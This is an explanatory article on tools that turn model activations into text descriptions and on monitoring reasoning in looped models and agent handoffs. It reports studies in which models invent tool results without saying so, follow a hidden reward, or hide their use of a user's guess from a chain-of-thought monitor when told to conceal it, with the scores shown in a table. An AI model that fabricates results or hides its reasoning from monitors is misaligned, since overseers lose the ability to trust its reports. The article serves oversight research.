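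In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested what the descriptions add to the text. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge facts such as a writer's native language or the period of a book. For almost all 32 wordings of the question, it did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the original text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so some of this benefit disappears when a stronger model reads the text.

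Another of their tests resembles a broken handoff. Qwen3-8B had to look up a fact or check a status with a tool that didn't work, and the researchers kept only the cases where it invented a result without saying so. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model's activations represented the result as invented. But the results varied greatly between training runs, and because the test included only invented results, it can't show how often the descriptions would falsely flag an honest answer.

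The tools seem weaker at explaining why a model gave an answer. When Bazzani and Mossing used descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused an error, neither longer training nor an improved tool raised the scores much. They cite a related result in which several activation methods were no better than reading the transcript at predicting how changing the prompt would affect behaviour. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, someone who suspects that a missing hedge changed a decision would learn more by restoring the hedge and rerunning the stage.

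### One more translation

Describing an activation takes another model call, so the meaning can drift at that step too. The description is harder to check than a summary because its source is a list of numbers that nobody can read directly.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it explains what the activation does, just as a passport number identifies a person without describing them. Suppose the first model always wrote "order" for a suggestion and "suggestion" for an order. The second model could learn to reverse the swap and reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the description would still mislead its readers.

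Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so a code in the exact wording is unlikely, but paraphrasing would not reveal a consistent swap of "order" and "suggestion". The training method protects better against such a swap, because both models first learn from ordinary summaries written by Claude and a penalty discourages moving too far from that style. Neither step guarantees that a particular claim is true.

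One way to answer the objection is to intervene, as in the Dallas experiment. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's state. The rhyme then ended on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This shows that the description had some connection to the output, but the added numbers might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

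A second experiment reduced this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system's instructions rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state influenced the choice but question whether it was a belief about the reward. Someone investigating semantic drift may not need to settle that, because if changing "order" to "suggestion" makes an agent wait for approval, the state matters whether or not it is a belief. The evidence is limited, however, because the model's original behaviour was brittle and apparently couldn't be reproduced through Anthropic's public service.

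Researchers can also test a tool that describes activations on planted facts, because they know the correct answer and can count errors. They could test for drift the same way, by giving a model pairs of requests that differ only in whether they say "suggest" or "delete" and checking whether the descriptions preserve the difference. They would also need runs where the model misread the request, to check that the tool describes the model's interpretation and doesn't just recover the prompt.

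Researchers are also trying to reduce false claims in the descriptions. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details became more common during standard training, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that their rate stayed roughly constant. Chen's alternative training method rewards descriptions for representing the range of activations that fit them, and it limited the growth in unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This improved accuracy, but using the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague.

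These corrections work best for claims that someone can check against the text. "The user mentions email" is easy to check, unlike "the model believes it has permission." *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore assesses each claim separately instead of accepting a whole description just because it leads to a good reconstruction.

### What developers use the tools for

Lindsey (December 2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding how neural networks work, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Another is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

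Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That judgement fits the evidence from planted facts and false descriptions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar turn towards practical problems a year earlier.

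The amount of computation required is another obstacle. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full. Covering a 750,000-token agent transcript would take about 375 million tokens.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens. This helped reveal invented results, which often extended over a passage, but made secret words harder to find because their signal was concentrated near the start of the reply. Averaging could also hide a dropped "may", whose signal could be just as brief. For now, it makes more sense to compare the texts first, then examine the activations around any suspicious change.

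### Looped models and handoffs without words

Some designs let a model compute more between words. A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times, rather than once as an ordinary language model does, so looping 48 layers 4 times gives the equivalent of 192 layers without adding parameters. The model can still write a chain of thought, but it may need fewer steps.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested this in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, using the open-weight Ouro models because researchers can change their number of loops. In five of the eight tasks, the user offered the correct answer as a guess, and a monitor checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged using it. In the other three, the user gave a condition that should affect the answer.

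The score adjusts for answers the model would have got right without the guess. Suppose the model succeeds 80% of the time with the guess and 40% without it. The guess accounts for at least half of the successes. If the monitor finds the guess acknowledged in 35% of all successes, the score is 35 ÷ 50, or 70%.

The table shows the three tasks on which the smaller model's score fell when the prompt told it to hide the guess.

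| Task | 4 loops (default) | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks, which included health questions and legal judgements, stayed fairly stable. The length of the reasoning changed little on most tasks, so shorter reasoning didn't explain the declines. In some examples, the model with more loops didn't mention the guess or presented it as a check on its own work.

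A separate comparison showed no sign that looping alone makes models harder to monitor. When given the same instruction to conceal, the looped model Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 78.75%, compared with 66.22–79.25% for six ordinary models of similar size or depth. The models also differed in training and ability, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between loop counts. Wang and colleagues also cite a September 2026 post in which Kuhn and colleagues found deep recurrent models harder to monitor robustly in one setting.

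The Ouro models have at most 2.6 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest systems. The declines also appeared under instructions to conceal, so they are weak evidence about accidental changes of meaning.

Other designs let a model reason in its internal state instead of in text. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on interviews with 25 experts, reports disagreement about whether this will replace written reasoning. If it did, an investigator could still compare the request with the answer, but would have no written steps to help locate an error between them.

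The same problem would arise between stages if agents exchanged internal states instead of messages. An investigator could save the state one agent sent and the state the next received, and use software to detect any change in the numbers. But the two agents could still interpret identical numbers differently. Entailment models and claim checks need text, so the investigator would first have to translate the state with a tool tested on that kind of model, and there would be no original message to check the translation against.
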